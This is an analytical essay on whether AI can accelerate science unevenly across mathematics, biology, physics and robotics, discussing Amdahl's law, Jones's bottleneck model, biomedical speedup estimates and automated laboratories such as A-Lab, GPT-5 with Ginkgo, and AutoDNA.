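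Easy checking may therefore have mattered most during training, when the models learned to reason on problems with checkable answers. If so, some of that skill could carry over to sciences where checking is hard, and the gap between mathematics and biology would be smaller than the difficulty of checking alone suggests.

Mathematics also needs no new data from the outside world, which might explain its lead just as well. But philosophy needs no laboratory either, and AI has not settled hundreds of open questions there. Philosophers have no quick way to check an answer, and quick checking probably accounts for a good part of the difference between the two fields.

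### The problems that AI was given

The solved problems are an unrepresentative sample of mathematics, since each was stated precisely enough for mathematicians to recognise a solution. According to Quanta Magazine, AI's greatest mathematical successes before the October collection came from problems that Paul Erdős had posed. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved his "unit distance" conjecture of 1946, which is simple to explain.

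Mathematicians also choose definitions, build theories and decide what is worth asking. Hassabis said at Davos that coming up with the question or the theory was "much much harder" than solving an existing problem. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that no immediate test can show whether some new concepts are worth keeping. Lean can confirm theorems about a new concept, but it cannot determine whether the concept is worth studying. Around 1830, Évariste Galois used what we now call groups to study which equations can be solved by a formula. Nobody at the time could have tested whether groups would later help physicists classify crystals and particles.

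Counting solved problems also measures progress poorly, because some results matter far more than others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems for testing AI, which mathematicians sort by significance. Nobody can use the 372 problems in the October collection to calculate how much AI speeds up mathematics.

### How fast people can absorb the results

People understand these proofs much more slowly than computers check them. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks distilling the ideas will take years. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports fears that AI will overwhelm peer review. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops to help mathematicians understand the major results.

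The delay matters less if AI does the next research. AI can build on a Lean proof that no human understands, and Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the October collection already cite the quasi-Riemann result. AI can also help people check each other's work. Around the time Alpöge released his proof, a 940-page attempt at the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had not left the writing to AI, went online. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres.

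The delay matters a great deal to mathematicians who mainly want to understand why something is true. Their field may be producing theorems many times faster than before while their own understanding grows at closer to the old pace.

### Whether faster mathematics speeds up the laboratory

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The theorems are weak evidence for this. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the quasi-Riemann result as "none". The result removes randomness from some algorithms, such as a test for prime numbers, but the random versions are already fast. People who use mathematics often act as if a famous conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, so the proof makes little difference to their work.

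The faster ways to multiply numbers and matrices are different because they give people new algorithms. But their advantage applies to large enough problems, and they may be slower than existing methods on problems of practical size.

Better algorithms could still help laboratories with simulation, imaging and data analysis. How much they help depends on how much of a project is computing. If a six-week cell experiment includes two days of analysis, instant analysis would shorten it by less than 5%. Astrophysicists who spend months simulating a galaxy could gain far more, provided the new methods run faster on real computers. Faster progress in mathematics might therefore help some parts of physics more than cell biology. A laboratory finding that came sooner because of one of the 2026 theorems would be convincing evidence.

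In *A golden age of science is coming*, Noah Smith (2026) argues optimistically that science no longer has to rely on a limited number of human researchers, so AI agents can work on many more questions at once. His argument does not depend on the theorems. The early signs he lists include Anthropic's work with six drug developers, which has produced about 35,000 antibody designs and is still largely preclinical.

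## The view that slow steps hold back every experimental science

Instant data analysis would barely shorten a six-week cell experiment, because analysis takes up so little of that time. Some economists and biologists apply the same reasoning to whole research projects and conclude that AI, however intelligent, will speed up laboratory sciences much less than Amodei expects.

### One project, step by step

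The arithmetic goes by the name of Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Divide each step's share of the time by that step's own speedup, add up the results, and divide 1 by the sum:

total speedup = 1 ÷ (share₁ ÷ speedup₁ + share₂ ÷ speedup₂ + …)

In a hypothetical 20-month biology project, half the time is desk work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing. Another 40% is hands-on laboratory work, and the remaining 10% is waiting for cells to grow.

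| | Desk work (months) | Laboratory work (months) | Waiting (months) | Total (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Desk work 100 times faster | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 10.1 | about 2 |
| Laboratory work 25 times faster as well | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Desk and laboratory work both instant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Once desk work is 100 times faster, better AI at the desk hardly matters, because making that work instant would save only another three days. Faster laboratory work becomes more valuable. It would speed up the original project by a factor of only 1.6, but the project with fast desk work by a factor of about 4. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how scientists use AI, found it largely absent from laboratory and field work, so most groups are still between the first two rows.

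Biomedical projects contain many other waits. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists 12 to 18 months to win a grant, many months to breed mice with the right genes, and further delays for ethics approval, data agreements, visas and peer review. Blekhman supposes, for illustration, that reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take 5% of a project. Doing them 100 times faster would then save less than 5% of the time.

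Some of these waits are easier to remove than the time a cell needs to divide. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own mouse facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman rightly points out that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. The example also suggests that a company with enough money can remove delays that seem permanent to university researchers.

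The ceiling of 10 in the table applies to one project, but a field runs thousands of projects at once. If faster desk work let biologists run three times as many projects at once, each in a tenth of the time, they could make findings 30 times as fast, provided they had enough laboratories and the projects did not depend on one another's results. Amdahl's law is therefore a better guide to how soon a long chain of experiments will finish than to how much a whole science will discover in a year.

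The shares of time can change as well. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science but warns that more intelligence might change the shares that the law treats as fixed. Suppose the two months of waiting consist of four two-week rounds of cell growth, because the first three experiments did not settle the question. If researchers designed the right experiment the first time, they would wait only two weeks, and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 40.

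Amodei's factor for biology is also ten, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law to explain the match. If 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI can make almost instant, and the other 10% is insights that must come one after another, AI can speed up science at most tenfold. The explanation is weak because it assumes the 90/10 split, and an 80/20 split would give a limit of five. It also treats insight as the slow step, whereas Amodei expects AI to have insights faster than any person and worries that the pace of cells and animals will limit progress.

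### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, set out a more general model in September 2025. The speedup depends on three things: the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly a shortage of work on one task holds back the rest. The last of these is the strength of bottlenecks, which Jones writes as θ (theta):

pace of progress ∝ (average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

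Here r is the amount of work done on a task, and θ is negative. The further θ falls below zero, the less extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, in which small values dominate. The harmonic mean of 1 and 100 is just under 2, while their ordinary average is 50.5. In the limit as θ falls toward negative infinity, tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and overall progress depends only on the task with the least work. Real laboratories can usually substitute to some extent. For instance, a team with better statistics can often get its answer from fewer mice.

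The model gives a ceiling on what AI could add even if its productivity were unlimited. At cost parity, AI does its tasks for exactly what people would charge. A laboratory with $100 and ten equally important tasks, five of them done by AI, spends $10 on each task and gets one unit of work on each. If AI became so productive that its five tasks cost nothing, the laboratory would move the spare $50 to the other five, spending $20 and getting two units of work on each.

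If tasks cannot substitute for one another, progress doubles, because the slowest tasks now go twice as fast. At θ = −1 it quadruples:

1 ÷ (½ ÷ ∞ + ½ ÷ 2) = 4

If AI does nine of the ten tasks, the whole $100 goes to the last one, which produces ten units. The ceiling is 10 without substitution and 100 at θ = −1. In general, the ceiling is 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share of tasks) without substitution, and the square of that at θ = −1.

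| Ceiling on the speedup | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution, budget stays where it was | 1 | 1 |
| No substitution, budget moves | 2 | 10 |
| θ = −1, budget stays where it was | 2 | 10 |
| θ = −1, budget moves | 4 | 100 |

Moving the budget therefore matters a great deal. A laboratory that did not move it would have unlimited AI work on some tasks and the same small amount of work as before on the others. Jones (2026) said in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that making half the tasks infinitely productive would only double progress. The third row of the table shows this case, in which the budget does not move.

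But while an extra $90 pays for more technicians and incubators, it does not make cells divide sooner. Jones measures progress per dollar, while the acceleration factor measures progress per year. A ceiling of 100 could be about right for a field whose remaining tasks are skilled work that laboratories can hire people to do, but it is far too high for a field whose remaining tasks are mostly waiting. Jones also assumes that wages stay the same, because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every biology laboratory tried to hire ten times as many people who can operate on mice, those people's wages would soar.

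The ceilings also depend heavily on θ, and the evidence for its value is thin. Jones relies mainly on a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But they compared teams with different members, so they learned how stronger and weaker researchers combine, and computers and laboratory equipment may combine differently.

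*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that such estimates can change greatly between reasonable measures of computing power. It estimates how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, which is called the elasticity of substitution. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and any value above 1 removes the ceiling. When the study counts total computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, so there is no ceiling. If it instead counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity is about zero, which gives a very low ceiling.

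Jones also argues from history that bottlenecks are strong. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have sped up tenfold. Telescopes vastly improved on the human eye, yet cosmologists still struggle with dark matter. He admits in the talk that progress in economics is hard to measure, so the argument is suggestive at best. But the examples do show that an enormous improvement in one important task can leave the hardest questions open.

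### How much work AI has to take over

Jones's own examples start from present research budgets, and some give much lower numbers. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of those things became infinitely productive, with θ at −1, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI accounted for only half of that spending, and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings stayed as they were, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

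Larger speedups require AI to take over work that people do now. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks and become infinitely productive at everything they do. If AI also takes over a quarter of what human researchers do, the speedup is at most a factor of 4. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225. To reach a factor of 10, AI must take over at least roughly half of the human work. At that share it would need infinite productivity, but at 80% it would need to be only about 10 times as productive as machines are now. Jones therefore considers it more important for AI to do more of the tasks than to do a few of them extremely well.

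Jones concludes that even the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei forecasts would not produce a tenfold speedup if more than half of human research tasks have to happen away from a computer. Amodei's geniuses can also operate robots and instruct technicians. Operating a robot would count as taking over the task, but instructing a technician would not, because a person still has to do the work, although good instructions might greatly reduce it.

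Jones applies the model to fields only in general terms. He expects superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expects more modest gains in both drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. In the talk, he says AlphaFold was a huge achievement but will not make finding cancer drugs ten times faster, because so many steps after finding a protein's shape take place in the laboratory.

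A broad goal such as making lives much longer faces two kinds of bottleneck. Medicine has to make progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, since a person cured of one can still die of another. Slow steps hold back research on each disease, and the diseases that are hardest to treat limit the gain in life expectancy.

Jones thinks researchers could measure the task shares field by field, but he gives none for biology, physics or robotics. His example is PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, divided into 8,316 small tasks. In 2025 the best AI system could replicate 21% of the work. AI has improved a lot since then. A similar test for cell biology would also have to include lab work.

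### Estimates for biomedical research

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks. Eight are mainly cognitive, from reading the literature to getting a paper published, and the ninth, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They then collected 20 speedups from 16 publications.

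Many of the figures were below 3, and most of the others were above 10 for physical tasks or above 50 for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose a factor of about 2 for the AI of the time and, for highly capable future AI, up to 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive ones.

The high figures come from narrow demonstrations. An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. Some of the physical speedups compare a machine that handles many samples at once with a person who does one experiment at a time. Hebenstreit and colleagues say they chose cautious values within the reported range, but acknowledge that researchers are more likely to publish impressive speedups. The demonstrations cannot establish whether AI could sustain a 100-fold speedup across years of varied desk work.

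Hebenstreit and colleagues applied the factors to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of biological waiting. The AI of 2025 would cut the project from 36 months to 19.5, a factor of 1.8. The future AI would cut it to 3.6 months, a factor of 10, and 3 of those months would be biological waiting.

The 24 months of cognitive work include some time spent waiting for approval and review. In the studies cited, ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. The rest of that time is spent in a queue, which won't become 100 times shorter just because AI can write a good review. If 6 of the 24 months were waiting time that AI didn't shorten, the future project would take about 9.5 months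 and the speedup would drop from a factor of 10 to under 4. Publication delays matter less where researchers post their findings online before review, as many do, because other scientists can start work on them at once.

The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the future factors to a project each had led and published. Those projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. Nearly all the researchers thought the factors were too high for the central parts of the work. Seven out of seven said so for designing experiments, and seven out of eight for carrying them out and for generating hypotheses. They were more open to large speedups in paperwork. Four out of seven found a hundredfold speedup plausible for ethics approval, and four out of eight for writing the paper.

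Some of their reasons concern steps that can't be shortened. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people can't be rushed, and another had studied a treatment's effect after three months, which can't be observed after one. The doubt about hypotheses instead concerns how capable AI will be, since thinking doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. AI's progress in mathematics since 2025 makes that doubt less persuasive. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Eight people are too few to represent biomedicine, but each had seen a project through from start to finish.

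Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out changes in method, such as replacing an animal experiment with a simulation or using AI to avoid unnecessary experiments. Their factor of 10 therefore applies to biology done roughly as it is now. Amodei expects most of the gain to come from new methods, so the two forecasts give the same number for different reasons.

### Whether more output can slow progress

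In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that speeding up the wrong step can be harmful, whereas in Amdahl's law it is only useless. They start from the fact that scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures progress has stayed level or slowed. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s to be about as important as those from the 1910s, despite vast growth in the number of researchers.

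One possible reason is that scientists can read only so much. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 10 of which contain an important new idea. A scientist who reads 200 of them at random will come across two of the important ones on average. Now suppose AI raises output to 5,000 papers, 20 of them important. The scientist still reads 200, and now comes across fewer than half as many important papers as before, even though the field has produced twice as many. In practice, scientists don't read at random but fall back on famous papers and famous names, which makes it even harder for a new idea to get noticed.

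Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons that would apply even if nobody were overwhelmed. Scientists often use AI tools badly, and errors in machine learning have affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields. AI may also help a wrong theory survive by making good predictions from it, as astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding small circles to the planets' paths. AI that solves a field's main problems may also drive people out of it. The mathematician William Thurston thought he had done this to the theory of foliations, the study of ways to slice a space into layers. He proved the big theorems so quickly that students went elsewhere, although plenty of interesting questions remained.

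Some evidence suggests that AI helps scientists more than it helps science. According to Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, the sociologist James Evans and co-authors found that researchers who use AI publish more, are cited more and are promoted sooner. They also found that AI-aided research covers a narrower set of questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists working on fashionable topics may have been quicker to adopt AI.

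The best reply is that AI can also read papers, not only write them. In the example above, a system that could pick out the 20 important papers from 5,000 would leave every scientist better off. It could also rerun the analysis in each paper and flag mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention projects that use AI to find errors. A commenter on their essay argues that it describes AI like the language models of July 2025, while the heads of AI companies are predicting what much more capable systems will do. If such systems also carry out the next round of research, human reading time will no longer limit progress. A drug company with its own laboratory can already act on an AI finding without waiting for the rest of its field to notice.

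This reply is weaker in biology than in mathematics, because nobody can quickly filter out wrong papers when their claims need a laboratory test. It also does not address the loss of human understanding, although Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this loss matters less where the aim is practical, as in weather forecasting.

Universities and journals could also change what they reward. *Let papers flow* (2026) discusses a proposal to redesign scientific institutions for a flood of AI-assisted papers. The University of Amsterdam's *AI can help scientists publish less* (2026) describes a similar hope that, under the right incentives, AI could help science stop treating the number of papers as a sign of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would like that too, but they note that earlier attempts to change these incentives have consistently failed. Their argument is a good reason to distrust paper counts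 but a much weaker reason to expect AI to slow discovery, because it assumes that AI will be far better at producing research than at checking it.

### What this implies for the order of fields

Amdahl's law implies that AI could most speed up the field that spends the smallest share of its time on steps AI cannot speed up. But the examples from biology, physics and robotics show that the limit depends heavily on the project. Growing the cells takes more than half the time of the *Pex19* edit, so the edit would be less than twice as fast even if everything else were instant. Ten robots could cut the seven-hour test of the robot hand to about 45 minutes. A physicist who needs new collisions has to wait for the LHC to restart.

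Judging by these examples, AI would speed up robot software most, then cell biology, then collider physics. It would speed up physics done entirely in simulation more than any of them. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a review of systems that automate research, ranks the physical sciences and engineering as harder to automate than computational research but easier than medicine. Its reason is that physicists and engineers can test many ideas with equations and simulators before they build anything. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the common forecast, but it compares physics with medicine, not with all of biology.

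Even if the order is real, it would be hard to detect at first. If unavoidable waiting takes 5% of the time in one field and 30% in another, AI that makes everything else twice as fast would speed up the two fields by factors of 1.9 and 1.5. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, the factors are about 17 and 3. So even if AI speeds up the sciences by similar amounts today, it could speed them up by very different amounts later.

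The ceilings are also sensitive to small errors. Raising the estimated share of unavoidable waiting from 5% to 10% of a field's work lowers the ceiling from 20 to 10, and hardly anyone could detect that difference in waiting by visiting laboratories. So this view gives good reason to doubt very large speedups in experimental work, but without measurements of the slow steps we can't use it to predict whether AI will speed up biology as a whole more than physics as a whole.

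Fields also differ in how easily they can shorten their slow steps. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI scientists could send their ideas to contract research organisations, companies that carry out experiments and trials for others. Biotechnology firms already use these companies heavily, but particle physicists have no spare collider available to hire.

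## The view that AI can speed up experiments too

Scientists have shortened many of the slow steps in their projects, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed, and AI could help them shorten more. If it does, the gaps between biology, physics and robotics may last only until researchers in the slower fields find better ways to experiment.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. In their simple starting model, progress depends on research effort, which has diminishing returns because researchers solve the easier problems first and because people working at the same time get in each other's way. A century of progress in a decade then requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once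 AI matches human researchers, or nearly ten million-fold in ten years.

The model leaves out experiments, so MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold, which is still well below the growth they forecast. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In Jones's model of bottlenecks it usually can't, so the forecast depends on experiments themselves becoming faster or more informative.

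MacAskill and Moorhouse give some reasons to expect AI to speed up experiments. AI could learn more from old data. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results. There would also be strong incentives to pay for more experiments. People directed by AI would run these at first, and robots would take over later.

Their forecast is about average progress, so gains in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make it come true even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. The forecast therefore gives no reason to think that particle physics would catch up.

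### Five ways to speed up testing

The simplest way to speed up experiments is to run more of them at once. Biologists use plastic plates that hold 384 tiny reactions, and roboticists can run the same software on ten robots. Some physicists can run many tests too. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes an automated laboratory that makes and measures an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per workday. Physicists who need a collider can't do this, because they have only one.

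Testing large numbers of molecules is of limited use on its own, however. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) points out that the space of possible molecules is too large to explore even with random libraries of 10^14 molecules. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a library of that size could cover every combination at only ten positions in the chain, and many proteins have hundreds.

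Researchers can also make tests smaller, which saves materials and lets them fit more tests into one machine. This works well in chemistry and molecular biology but does little for a robot hand, which has to be big enough to pick up a cup. Packing tests closely can change their results, too. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tried one recipe for making protein in two containers, with 20 microlitres of liquid in each. It yielded about 3 grams per litre in a small tube but only 0.3 in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the plate.

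Choosing better experiments helps every field, since it needs no new equipment. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, in which software estimates the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks the one most worth trying. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent set up and supervised such a search for a chemical reaction, raising the yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. Language models can also choose the experiments directly. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a language model matched the colours of target dye mixtures in fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation needed. Mixing dyes is an easy problem, so this is only weak evidence about harder ones. Physicists stand to gain a lot from better choices because each hour on a large machine is expensive.

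Simulation can replace some tests. It helps most where people know the equations, as they do for the motion of a robot arm or airflow over a wing. MacAskill and Moorhouse say simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields including robotics, materials science and biochemistry. The speed of progress in robotics will depend partly on high-quality training data and on how well researchers combine simulation with an understanding of the physical world, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). A living cell is much harder to simulate because thousands of kinds of molecules interact in it and biologists have not measured most of those interactions.

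Finally, researchers can build new instruments that may measure things older ones couldn't, however many were used. Cheap sequencing did this for biology. Particle physics probably depends on new instruments more than biology or robotics does, but its instruments take the longest to build.

### Ten mouse experiments in a row

None of these methods fully removes serial dependence. Suppose a team needs ten mouse experiments, each lasting 12 weeks, and has to see each result before choosing the next experiment. The work takes 120 weeks however many mice the team uses. If the team can test more possibilities in each round and needs only three rounds, the work still takes 36 weeks.

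Whether testing more at once reduces the number of rounds depends on the question. A team looking for the right dose of a drug might try one dose per round and learn whether the right one is higher or lower, which halves the range. Ten rounds would narrow the range about a thousandfold. If the team instead tries nine evenly spaced doses at once, each round narrows the range to a tenth, so three rounds achieve the same result.

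| Rounds | Doses tried in each round | Groups of mice in total | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 120 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 24 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 12 |

Going from ten rounds to three takes less than three times as many mice, but going from two rounds to one takes 16 times as many. Nobody needs to know a dose this precisely, and real results would be noisier, but it is common for the last savings in time to take far more resources than the first.

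The team can test more options in each round only because it knows them in advance. If the first experiment shows that the drug damages the kidneys, the team needs another round to answer a question it hadn't planned for. If an AI had predicted the damage, the team could have added a kidney test to the first round. Better prediction therefore reduces the number of rounds, though each result that nobody predicted still adds one.

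The team could also try to shorten each 12-week round. If a blood test in week 4 predicted the outcome in week 12, three rounds would take 12 weeks instead of 36. But someone would first have to show that the test was reliable, which would take at least one full-length experiment.

### The A-Lab and its materials

Automated laboratories combine several of these methods. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle. Software uses existing knowledge to choose an experiment and turns it into instructions, which robots carry out. The software then analyses the data and updates its model before choosing the next experiment.

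A well-known early example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders and is described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). Robots mix ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind up the product and X-ray it to identify which crystals have formed. The software takes its first recipes from published research, and if they yield too little of the target material, it works out new ones from the reactions it has observed. In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day. The team originally reported making 41 new materials out of 58 attempted.

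In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random, and X-rays cannot always distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

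In a correction published in January 2026, *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) now count 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four more inconclusive. They say they had meant that the materials were new to the laboratory's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They still maintain that the A-Lab made most of its targets, but they no longer claim that the materials were new to science, which mattered most for discovery. The robots had worked for 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the paper. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still gives the original figure of 41 new compounds.

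Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Chemists usually deal with this by grinding the powder again and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the software could not choose those steps. When researchers reground samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets. Three other failures probably came from errors in the calculations that had predicted the materials.

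*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now completes its cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It still stops overnight when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. The factor of 100 applies to running experiments, and useful materials may be arriving much more slowly.

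### Cheaper protein from GPT-5

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks applied the same approach to biology. They worked on cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists break cells open and use the machinery inside to make proteins in a tube or plate. The mixture contains many ingredients that affect one another, so it is hard to improve by reasoning alone. The companies connected GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston and had the model look for the cheapest way to make a fluorescent protein.

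Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. GPT-5 designed the plates, and a program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round. The laboratory tested about 29,500 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. Michael Jewett of Stanford, whose laboratory worked on that earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

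Besides loading the machines, Smith and colleagues wrote the robots' protocols, adjusted ingredients that were clumping or hard to dispense, improved the cell extract and changed the DNA. The results jumped in the fourth round, but GPT-5 had just received internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and the better extract and DNA were introduced at the same time. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's own ideas.

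Only 2 of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong and filled every well with only two sugars. A bigger problem is that the recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins, three did not show up at all. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that the work still needed experienced operators.

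The timing gives some support to the view that experiments can speed up. The project lasted six months, but its six rounds involved only 20 hours of waiting each, or five days in total. Most of the remaining time presumably went on running hundreds of plates, finding new ingredients and fixing the chemistry. Better organisation could shorten all of that work, and the last three rounds took only two months.

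### Longer runs in late 2026

A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has since run a much longer experiment with little human help. Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the system, AutoDNA, in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in November 2026. One AI agent plans the work and hands it to others that search the literature, design experiments, write code and control more than 20 types of instrument. *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report by 网易科技, describes a 203.5-hour run in which AutoDNA stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA, then read them and recovered the data exactly. The run took 11,382 machine steps, nearly one a minute. People mostly cleared waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them.

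AutoDNA also searched for a better way to build DNA with enzymes. It reached an average yield of 97.8% for each added letter, about as high as human experts had published. The clearest gain in speed came from scheduling several experiments that needed the same instruments, which AutoDNA finished in about a third of the usual time. It also tests its code in a simulated laboratory, where one test revealed an instruction to measure a sample before it was in the instrument.

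James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, wrote in a *Nature* commentary that instruments from different manufacturers often need different code. He thinks that without a common standard, every automated laboratory could become a custom engineering project. A team in Toronto is trying to automate the setup of experiments as well. In its "self-building laboratory", described in DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026), AI identifies missing equipment and plans how robots should assemble the experiment.

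AI systems have also begun to catch the kind of error the A-Lab made. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's laboratory agent initially identified a molecule as an improvement in a screen involving the protein myoglobin. Control experiments showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Google's researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

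Most of these laboratories improve a number that people have chosen, such as a yield or a price. That is useful, but much of biology consists of finding out how something works. An updated robot scientist called Eve comes closer to doing that. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), from the Swedish university Chalmers, describes how Eve identified open questions about yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results.

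### Cell growth and beam time

Sceptics can reply that automation cannot make cells grow faster or give physicists more time on the LHC. DeBardeleben thinks automated laboratories are most useful where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments. They help much less in fields that depend on unique observations, fieldwork or large facilities.

The reply is only partly right about cells, because biologists can sometimes choose a method that avoids the wait, such as cell-free synthesis. Someone still has to grow bacteria for the extract, but one batch supplies many tests. The reply holds better for studies of a drug's long-term effects, because the passage of time is part of what they study.

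The reply is strongest for colliders, because better planning and simulation do not produce more collisions. Getting more collisions requires upgrading the machine or building another.

Robots might eventually speed up the building too. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once robots can do almost all skilled manual work, they could build more robots, factories and power stations, so industry would grow without waiting for human workers. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss three phases of this growth: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build things atom by atom. An economy in the second phase could presumably build a collider in much less than the nearly 14 years CERN took from approval to first beams.

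Today's laboratory robots are a long way from that. *AutoBio* (Lan et al., 2026) tested models that control robots in a simulated biology laboratory and found significant gaps in precise handling. But researchers can already automate a good deal of molecular biology, chemistry and materials science. So even if every bottleneck eventually shrinks, the gap between these fields and collider physics will probably widen first, and it could stay wide for many years.

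## Whether biology has the data AI needs

Automated laboratories produce new data, and biologists already have a great deal that AI could learn from. Agrawal and colleagues call biology "data-rich", while Amodei thinks much of its data is of poor quality. They mean different kinds of data, and AI has done far better with some kinds than with others.

### Hassabis's three conditions

The three conditions that Agrawal and colleagues use to tell which problems suit AI come from Demis Hassabis, who spells them out in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026):

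- The answer lies in a huge space of combinations, too large to search one by one.
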